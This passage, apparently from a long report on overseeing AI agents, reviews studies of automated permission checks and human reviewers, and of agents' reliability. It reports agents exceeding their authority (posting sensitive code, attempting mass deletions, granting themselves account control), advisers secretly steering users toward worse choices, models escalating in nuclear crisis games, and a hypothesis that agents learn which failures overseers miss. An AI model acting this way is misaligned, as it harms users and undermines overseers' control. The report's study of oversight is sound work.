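IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious errors in method or code in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it. But only 11 people worked without AI, apparently by choice, so the gap could partly reflect differences between the two groups of analysts. It's still quite plausible that an agent could both prevent coding errors and settle the judgement calls.

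A separate experiment tested bad advice. Sabour, Liu and colleagues published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the design. The 233 participants rated four options for an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after talking to an AI adviser. One option was designed to be the best. Advisers secretly instructed to promote a worse one multiplied the odds that participants preferred it by roughly five to eight. In the financial decisions, 79% to 87% of participants still called those advisers helpful. These were ordinary people making small choices, so the numbers won't carry over to emergency managers. But the experiment does show that people can follow an AI even when the option it promotes is worse.

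### One dangerous command in a long session

Claude Code normally needs its user's approval to run a command that could do damage. In "auto mode", a second AI model reviews the commands and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared this automated review with human review.

A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ever ran.) The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the automated check stopped 89% of the same ones. The published totals give the full breakdown:

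| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column is relevant to anyone planning to have a person review what an automated check lets through. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of them, about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. Adding the testers would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

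People also did worse as the requests accumulated. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. The testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who always clicked fastest, which would make the effect of fatigue look larger than it is.

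With the evacuation figures from earlier and a loss of *L* = 1,000, a reviewer who stops 17% of harmful plans gains 1.91 per plan over unchecked action. At 5% there is a loss of 0.49. (That assumes the reviewer still takes the same time and still stops some good plans. Someone who approves almost everything without reading costs less, but then there isn't much of a review left to pay for.)

There are two reasons not to treat 13.6% as the detection rate of human reviewers in general. First, the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke. Someone about to delete their own company's customer records would presumably check more carefully, and an emergency manager with a town at risk more carefully still. Second, the experiment tested only one quick kind of review, a yes-or-no request in the middle of other work. It provides little evidence of how well a manager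 would do after studying a map and a plan for ten minutes.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in a post announcing that it would become the default. The experiment used clearly dangerous commands, which the automated check exists to block, and had no matching figure for how many harmless commands each side would have stopped. Willison (2026), a software developer, made a similar complaint about other results in the post, on attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads, and asked for more independent confirmation.

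These objections weaken the comparison more than they show that human reviewers are reliable. People missed 86% of the clearly bad commands. Even if real stakes tripled their detection rate, they would still miss more than half. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which seems sensible only if that review is very different from the one it tested.

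### Why a stress test found an 81% miss rate

In an independent test four months earlier, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an older version of the same automated check missed most of the actions it should have stopped. The researchers built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine software maintenance, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. Each request made the user's aim clear but left something open, such as exactly which files to delete. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and the check let 115 of those (81%) through.

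The check examined commands but not edits to files inside the project, and the agent sometimes got the same result by editing a file. This accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. Among the actions it did examine, the check missed 70% of those it should have blocked and blocked 32% of the legitimate ones.

The other cause is the kind of action. Miss rates for the same product vary enormously with what the testers count as harmful:

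| Test of the automated check | Harmful actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tester experiment | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic's earlier figure from real use | Cases where the agent did more than the user wanted | 17% |
| AmPermBench, April 2026 | Actions outside an authorisation that the user left vague | 81% |
| AmPermBench tasks, November 2026 | The same, with a newer version | 54% |

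The check seems to have responded to how alarming an action looked, which is a poor guide to whether the user had allowed it. Erasing a database looks dangerous to anyone, but deleting a colleague's old test files looks exactly like deleting your own. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives further results from the April test that fit this explanation. The check missed 94% of unauthorised actions on single objects, compared with 78% of those on many objects at once. It also blocked more of the legitimate actions when the setting looked riskier, 35% compared with 9%.

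The November figure comes from Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, who ran the same tasks on three current products. Claude Code's check missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions, Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35, and OpenAI Codex's missed 78 of 84. None of the three blocked unauthorised actions at a significantly different rate from authorised ones. Claude Code's check was also inconsistent, missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs.

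A more capable checking model didn't solve the problem. It missed slightly more with Codex and Qwen Code. With Claude Code, it appeared to cut the misses to one, but only because it refused to answer at the second stage of the check, which the product treats as a block. The stronger model also blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

Yang and colleagues then looked at what information was available to the checks. In 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions across the three products, the rule the action broke appeared nowhere in the user's request or in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a certain range of projects and didn't mention that some belonged to someone else. It's a bit harsh to call that a miss, because no reviewer could have applied the rule without already knowing it.

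But the user may well have known it. Neither study gave the same actions to people, so nobody has measured whether a person would do better on them. There is reason to think a person who read the request would, because the software doesn't have this information. Suppose the town's planner tries to send an evacuation alert to a campsite across the county line, where the neighbouring county has told people to shelter in place. A program that searches for dangerous orders would pass this one because it looks like all the others. A manager who remembered the neighbouring county's phone call would stop it, unless dozens of earlier requests that night had left them too tired to read it carefully.

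### Automation bias, approval fatigue and skill loss

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They draw on decades of automation research to describe several ways this happens.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Anchoring* strengthens this tendency, because people are more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming a view. In 77% of decisions in the analysts trial, the agent made its suggestion before the analyst had taken a position.

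Experience doesn't reliably protect people from being misled. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with the software. In another experiment, a false listing price swayed experienced estate agents' valuations as much as it swayed students'. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents denied it and credited their professional judgement. In the analysts trial, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the AI agent's influence.

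Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, found more benefit from expertise. Twenty professionals thought aloud while using the same AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, but finished less of the test. The study is small, and its findings may be compatible with the trial's. Experts can find the error in an invalid solution, but the trial gave its analysts two valid options, so there was no error to find. A county might therefore expect an experienced manager to catch an impossible bus schedule but still adopt the planner's assumption about who will leave.

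*Approval fatigue* means that reviewers pay less attention as requests accumulate. It doesn't depend on trust in the AI, so a manager who thinks the planner is mediocre can still stop reading after forty harmless requests. Training people to be sceptical may therefore reduce automation bias without reducing fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues add that the person approving an agent's actions usually also wants the job finished, and every refusal delays it.

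*Skill loss* happens more slowly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, yet they still have to handle the rare and difficult cases. After five quiet years with the planner, the town's manager might never have drawn an evacuation zone by hand, and the planner could first fail during the worst fire in the county's history.

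The evidence for skill loss among people who oversee AI agents is the weakest of the three. The tester experiment and the analysts trial covered single sessions, so they can't show what happens over years. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code, and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither measures how many errors an overseer catches. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a person judges a search result before anything happens, but has to follow an agent through many steps while it acts. That makes the overseer's job harder, but doesn't prove that skills decline.

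Careless approvals could also make the AI worse. If a developer trains a planner to win approval, and tired managers approve whatever reads smoothly, the planner will learn to write smooth summaries. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this and of a worse possibility, that an agent learns which failures its overseers tend to miss. Both are hypotheses about the effects of training.

### Remedies and how well they work

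Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty possible remedies, from enforced breaks to separating the reviewer's job from that of anyone who benefits from an approval. Most are reasonable, but few have been measured for their effect on the number of errors people catch, and those measurements are often indirect.

Deciding before seeing the advice should counter anchoring. The manager could write down how many people will leave and which road worries them most before opening the planner's proposal. In the analysts trial, people who had already taken a side kept it 40% of the time when the agent recommended otherwise, whereas analysts overall went against the agent on 14% of the choices. The trial didn't randomly assign people to commit first, and those who did may have had stronger views. They still switched more often than not, so writing down an answer is probably a partial defence. The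 written answers would also let the county count how often the manager changes their mind after seeing the proposal, and check afterwards whether the manager's first answer or the planner's was right.

Showing alternatives is a remedy for one-sided advice. In the trial with analysts, the agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and in 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. According to IT之家, the researchers suggest that agents present the strongest argument for each side or ask for the user's view first. The researchers haven't tested this. The study of intensive-care doctors in the previous section suggests that people will think about an option if they see it, but it doesn't show that they will choose better. An agent that argues both sides can also argue one of them badly. An alternative plan from a different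 model, or from the county's paper scheme, would be harder to slant.

Planted errors can measure how often a reviewer catches faults, even if they don't improve attention. A county could slip a plan with a known fault into a drill and see whether the manager stops it, much as the tester experiment did with commands. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a change of task or more training. A few tests can be enough to identify a poor reviewer. If a manager misses ten planted errors out of ten, the county can be 95% confident that the true detection rate for errors like those is below about 26%. Estimating the detection rate of a middling reviewer takes many more tests, because ten catches out of twenty are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 27% to 73%. The planted faults also have to resemble the planner's real ones, because a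 manager who spots a bus with no driver may still miss a wrong departure rate.

One way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run a single command, which suggests that they engage more with plans. But a plan may also just contain more to disagree with, and a rejection isn't necessarily correct. The tester experiment gives a rough upper limit on what cutting the number of requests could achieve by itself. If every request got the attention that people gave early in a session, the detection rate would rise from about 5% to about 17%, which would still leave about five out of six dangerous commands approved.

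Pointing reviewers at the right cases may help more. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort through emails reported as possible scams. The agent ranked the emails by priority and explained its verdict on each one. Compared with a control group, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. The ranking and the explanations both contributed. However, this is another company testing its own product, and reported emails contain far more real threats than a planner's orders should. Also, when the AI sets the order, a threat it wrongly classifies as harmless goes to the bottom of the list, where a busy analyst may never reach it.

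The largest measured improvement came from telling the software the rules. Yang and colleagues added one statement to each request, saying for example that the agent could delete only files that belonged to the user and to a particular project. They then had the three automated checks judge the same actions again:

| Automated check | Missed, original request | Missed, with the rules | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, with the rules |
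|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which is unusual because a stricter check normally also stops more good actions. Across nine models tested with the same procedure, misses fell from 58% to 9%. Letting the models also see the output of the agent's earlier commands made no real difference without the rules, but with the rules it cut misses to 2%.

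The agents also behaved differently when they reran all the maintenance tasks with the rules in the request. They proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs, so the checks had nothing to catch. In the town's case, the manager would spend an hour in spring writing down which zones the planner may alert, which roads it may use and who it must phone first, and this may be more useful than any number of approvals at 3 a.m.

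The figures are a best case, because the added statements contained exactly the rules that the researchers used to mark the answers. A county has to think of its rules before it needs them, and it will probably remember the county line and the nursing home but miss another rule and discover the omission only during a fire.

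## Tests of AI systems that plan and act alone

If reviewers miss most bad plans, a town's safety depends mainly on how rarely its planner produces one. In the review inequality, *p* is the share of plans that are harmful, and most of the examples so far set it at 2% for convenience. Tests of AI working alone show why using a single figure can be misleading.

Average performance is the share of attempts that succeed, while dependability is how much someone can count on each attempt to succeed. Suppose two AI planners each fail in one evacuation out of twenty. One fails at random, so the evacuation manager never knows when to take over. The other fails only when the wind changes direction, which the manager can watch for.

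### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and defines each task's length as the time skilled people take to do it. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it is doubling about every 3.6 months.

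This is very fast progress, but a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the 27-hour tasks. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that many uses require much more than 50% reliability and that the test tasks are relatively clean. They add that the time a human needs for a task measures its difficulty, not how long an agent can safely work unattended.

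Horizons are much shorter at higher reliability. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's results for GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Newer models can do far more, but the gap between those two figures helps to estimate how much shorter a 27-hour horizon might be at higher reliability. One rough method assumes that a model has the same risk of making a task-ending mistake in every hour of work. Another assumes that success falls with task length along the same S-shaped curve as for GPT-5, so the odds of success at a task of *t* hours are about (27/*t*)^0.81.

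| Success rate required | Longest task if the risk per hour is constant | Longest task on GPT-5's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

These are extrapolations, and the bottom row is little more than a guess. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Both 99% estimates fall in that range. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time is much more robust, and changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

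### Getting easy questions right every time

AI systems also fail on short, easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. The researchers used these answers to calculate how often a model would be right on one try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each of a family's four questions four times.

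The top five models got 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Four of the 18 models show how the two figures can separate:

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
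| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra makes most of its errors on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. It therefore gets all 16 answers right much more often than it would if its errors were independent, which would be about 70% of the time. For the same reason, giving it four tries raises its score by only 0.1 points. GPT-6 Luna's errors are more random, and four tries raise its score by more than ten points, provided that someone can recognise the right answer. A county that runs its planner four times and compares the plans would catch random slips, but not a mistake that the planner makes every time.

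About three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image. In 31% of them, the model misjudged a position, direction or path, a worrying weakness in a planner that works from maps and aerial photographs. More reasoning helped little with this. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of mathematical and rule-following families it got completely right from 55% to 98%, but the share of vision families only from 67% to 70%.

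In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. In an evacuation, the equivalent error would be a plan that suits a typical fire but misses how this one differs.

The error rates are probably higher than for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their development panel got wrong. People aren't perfectly consistent either; individual testers answered the original question from each family correctly 91% of the time. The questions test many of the skills a planner needs, such as keeping track of where things are, but they don't test planning itself.

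### How small errors add up over a long plan

In a long plan, each step is another chance to fail. Suppose a plan has *n* steps, an error occurs at each step with probability ε, and the planner notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do any damage. If the steps are independent, the whole plan succeeds with probability:

(1 − ε·(1 − *r*))^*n*

| Error rate per step | Share of errors repaired | 10 steps succeed | 50 steps succeed | 100 steps succeed |
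|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | None | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 3% | 90% | 97% | 86% | 74% |
| 1% | None | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 1% | 50% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Over 100 steps, a planner that makes an error in 3% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors is about twice as likely to finish without an unrepaired error as one that makes an error in 1% of steps and repairs none. A single-step error rate is therefore a poor predictor of success on a long plan unless testers also measure how often the planner repairs its errors.

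Recovery has limits, though, because some errors are irreversible. If a fifth are, the planner can repair at most 80% of its errors. With a 1% error rate per step, a 100-step plan would then succeed at most 82% of the time.

A planner that revises its own work can also introduce errors into steps that were right. Suppose it gets 1% of steps wrong at first, then repairs 90% of those errors. The chance that all 100 steps of a plan succeed is then about 90%. If it also spoils 0.5% of its good steps, that chance falls to about 55%.

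Real errors often occur together. An out-of-date map can break many steps at once, and a planner that checks its plan against the same map won't repair any of them. Zhu and Cai argue that verification has to compare the actual state of the world with the goal, and that asking the model whether it succeeded isn't enough. They also conclude from their review of work up to August 2026 that the public evidence that agents can take a wider range of actions is more convincing than the evidence that they finish tasks robustly or recover from errors.

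### Work that calls for judgement

AI does much better on questions that are easy to check, such as whether there are enough buses, than on questions of judgement, such as whether to believe a single report of smoke in the canyon.

METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

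Performance is uneven even within one company's technical work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (the process of running a trained model). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with estimates on METR's scale, using the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. The estimated length was 33 times that in OpenAI's data and 41 times that in Google's. These ratios are rough because they are one commentator's reconstruction and a company's daily work differs from METR's tasks in many ways. Even a much smaller gap would matter to a county that relied on test results to choose an AI planner.

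An AI planner might also stick too closely to its first plan. This would be a problem in an evacuation, where first plans often rest on guesses that later information proves wrong. If the planner also tends to rate its own plans above others, asking it to compare its plan with the manager's may not reveal which is better.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A crisis between states is an extreme test of planning, because each side must plan around an opponent whose intentions it doesn't know. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. That year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the scenario's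 framing strongly affected the models' choices. AI has changed a great deal since 2024, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

Payne, at King's College London, had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a model's action with a more extreme one, and only that model knew it was accidental.

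Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself. The table gives the share in which it reached each level of escalation or a higher one:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in one. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through simulated accidents, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Both choices were already extreme enough for an accident to turn them into all-out war.

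No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

Deadlines seem to have made GPT-5.2 escalate much more often. It went as far as using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Payne concludes that safety tests need to vary the time pressure. An AI evacuation planner that is cautious in a drill with no time pressure may likewise behave differently when a fire is an hour away.

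The models' written reasoning was also a poor guide to what they would do. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation but escalated to a strategic nuclear threat in the same turn. If a plan's summary says the forecast may be too optimistic, a manager shouldn't assume that the plan allows for this.

One objection to these results is that nobody dies in a game, so a model playing a national leader may write what such a character would do in a thriller. Payne's set-up arguably encouraged this by describing one leader as unpredictable, warning in one scenario that the opportunity might not come again, and ending every game with a winner. This is a strong reason not to treat 86% as the chance that a model advising a real government would recommend using nuclear weapons. It is a weaker reason to ignore the differences between models, since all three played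 under the same rules.

Payne's games had no human players, so they don't show that people would have been more restrained under those rules. National leaders have not used nuclear weapons in a war since 1945, but they knew the consequences would be real. The 2024 comparison with experts is more informative because people and models faced the same scenario, but the models it tested are now obsolete. Repeating Payne's games with current models and human experts would help separate the effect of the game from the effect of the AI.

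### How often agents exceed their authority

A planner can also complete its task and still do something that nobody authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, measured how often agents do this. The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. Each task has an instruction, a test of completion and a list of actions that go beyond what the user asked for. A run counted as exceeding the agent's authority if the agent took at least one action on that list, even if the action did no harm.

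For example, a user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent finds the right answer, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply that contains sensitive code. The user had allowed it to read the forum, not to post there. Similarly, if a manager asks an AI planner to suggest bus routes, it might also book the buses.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models at low and high reasoning effort, each with three different *harnesses* (the software that connects a model to its tools). The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. Changing only the harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 13.5% to 18.9%, so a county should test the complete planner, not just the model inside it.

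Capable models still overstepped their authority. Three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, and 19.1% of all completed runs included an unauthorised action. Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped at similar rates whether or not the action was directly harmful. Tasks where it wasn't accounted for 37% of the oversteps, which a test that looked only for harm would have missed.

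Agents also overstepped without an attacker. In matched tasks, they did so in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, compared with 17.6% when researchers planted malicious instructions in their surroundings. Examples of these ordinary pressures in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) include vague instructions and tempting items just outside the task.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. But the agents decided for themselves when to ask, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. Some agents that consulted the user still overstepped, even though the simulated user refused any unauthorised action they proposed. An agent may therefore ask about one step and then take another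 without asking.

The tasks recreate situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the 19.2% isn't an estimate for everyday use. The study could also undercount unauthorised actions, because it counted only those on each task's list. Each run lasted at most five minutes, and Zhang and colleagues leave longer tasks for future work. An evacuation lasting several hours would give a planner many more opportunities to take unauthorised actions.

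The researchers also left the unauthorised actions technically possible, to see what agents would do when nothing stopped them. A county can block such actions, for example by giving a planner that only drafts alerts no access to the system that sends them.

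## Records from systems in use

The tests so far used tasks written by researchers. Records from systems in use come from real work, where mistakes lose money or equipment, and they show how people supervise AI outside a study. Their main weakness is that nobody has marked the harmful plans in advance, so a record can show how often a manager rejected an order but not how often the rejection was right.

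Public records are also incomplete. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers, and noted which parts of each system were clearly visible. Forty documents showed how the agent used its tools, and 37 showed how the system kept track of what it did. Only six showed where a person or a rule could stop an action, four showed a check independent of the agent, and two showed how to recover from a mistake. Developers may have checks that they don't describe, but a county choosing an AI planner from documents like these would learn much more about what it can do than about how it could be stopped.

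### What Claude Code users approve and reject

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, but according to Anthropic they approve 97% of its requests to run a single command.

An approval rate of 97% isn't proof of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. Two users could have the same approval rate and very different detection rates:

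| | Attentive user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped, out of 20 | 18 | 3 |
| Harmless requests stopped, out of 980 | 12 | 27 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The experiment with 1,053 testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, suggests that many users are closer to the second column. Users' settings suggest the same. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a request, and many of these rules covered almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. The 97% therefore covers only the requests that still reached a person.

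Reviewing an agent's plan has some advantages over reviewing its steps. The user sees the plan before the agent has changed anything, and the plan shows what the steps are for. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder holds old test results or the only copy of a customer's records, but a user who reads that the agent plans to "replace the customer database" can object.

The 39% is the share of all plans that users rejected, not the share of faulty plans they caught. Suppose one plan in ten has a serious fault and users catch every one. Out of 1,000 plans, they would reject 100 for serious faults and 290 for other reasons. A user may prefer a different method, or may realize only on seeing the plan that the request left something out.

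Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence about why people reject an agent's plan. It used an AI model to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. The reasons for interrupting an agent probably overlap with those for rejecting its plan, though the two aren't the same.

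Approving a plan is also an incomplete check, because the user hasn't seen the commands that will carry it out. A county could have its manager spend ten minutes reviewing the 5 p.m. plan, then use a program to block any alert to a zone that the approved plan doesn't include. The manager would still have to catch any faults in the plan itself.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval with harm under its automated check. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

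Harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

This is rare evidence about harm in real work, and it agrees with the tester experiment. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the software flagged each kind. Suppose it flags 1,000 of every 100,000 manually approved sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 automatically checked ones. The manual group would then contain 63 seriously harmful sessions and the automated group 72. The ranking reverses if the software flags automatically checked sessions more than about 2.6 times as often. That is possible because those sessions can run much longer. *Running auto mode in production*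 (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the automated check than under the previous default.

Users also chose how to supervise each session. Someone about to change a live database has a good reason to approve each command by hand, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes production changes. Manual sessions may therefore include more of the work that could cause a serious accident, which would raise their harm rate even if people reviewed the commands well.

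Users' own rules also complicate the comparison. In a manual session, a broad rule can let a harmful command run without anyone being asked to approve it. The automated mode suspends the broadest rules, so part of its advantage may come from checking commands that nobody was checking before. That would still improve safety, but it wouldn't show that the program judges commands better than a person who reads them.

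The sessions all came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic gives no session counts, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. The comparison is reasonable evidence that the automated check is safer than manual approval as most people practise it, but much weaker evidence about careful review by an expert. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but warns against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

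Anthropic also describes three actions that the check stopped inside the company. In one long session, Claude tried to end processes across about 2,000 "pods" (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another case, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public website. In the third, Claude responded to a request for permission to read billing data by trying to grant a role with full control of the account. These examples show what such a check can catch, but without a matching list of misses they don't give a detection rate.

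### How much freedom people give an agent

People give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience with it. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.)

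Experienced users seem to stop approving each action and instead step in when something looks wrong, moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of those who start. The data don't show whether the interruptions came before or after any damage.

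Watching an agent and interrupting it works better for software than for most other plans, because a developer can test code before releasing it and go back to the old version if it fails. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work may take much more effort in fields such as law and medicine, which could slow the shift to this kind of oversight.

Among agents that other companies had built on Claude, some human involvement was visible in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on the most complex. The tasks with the most room for error therefore got the least supervision, which isn't surprising, because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

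The agent can partly make up for this by asking for clarification. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but it is unknown whether it asked at the right moments. In the robot-planning test described earlier, older models timed their requests for help little or no better than chance.

Only 0.8% of nearly a million actions in this data seemed to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 200 actions would have about an 80% chance of including at least one. Most irreversible actions do no harm, but a person who reviews only the finished work will be too late to prevent the ones that do.

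Companies that use the automated check have kept some decisions for people. Vorwerck interviewed staff at three of them for Anthropic, which presumably chose satisfied customers, so their praise is weak evidence. The exceptions they make are more informative:

| Company | What the agent does without approval | What people still review |
|---|---|---|
| Nuro, which develops self-driving technology | Experiments overnight to improve a measurable score | Comments on colleagues' code |
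| Gusto, which makes business software | Compiles daily notes and works across several code collections | One engineer checks every action on live infrastructure by hand |
| Garner Health, a healthcare technology company | Researches the company's code and writes changes | Messages and emails to other people |

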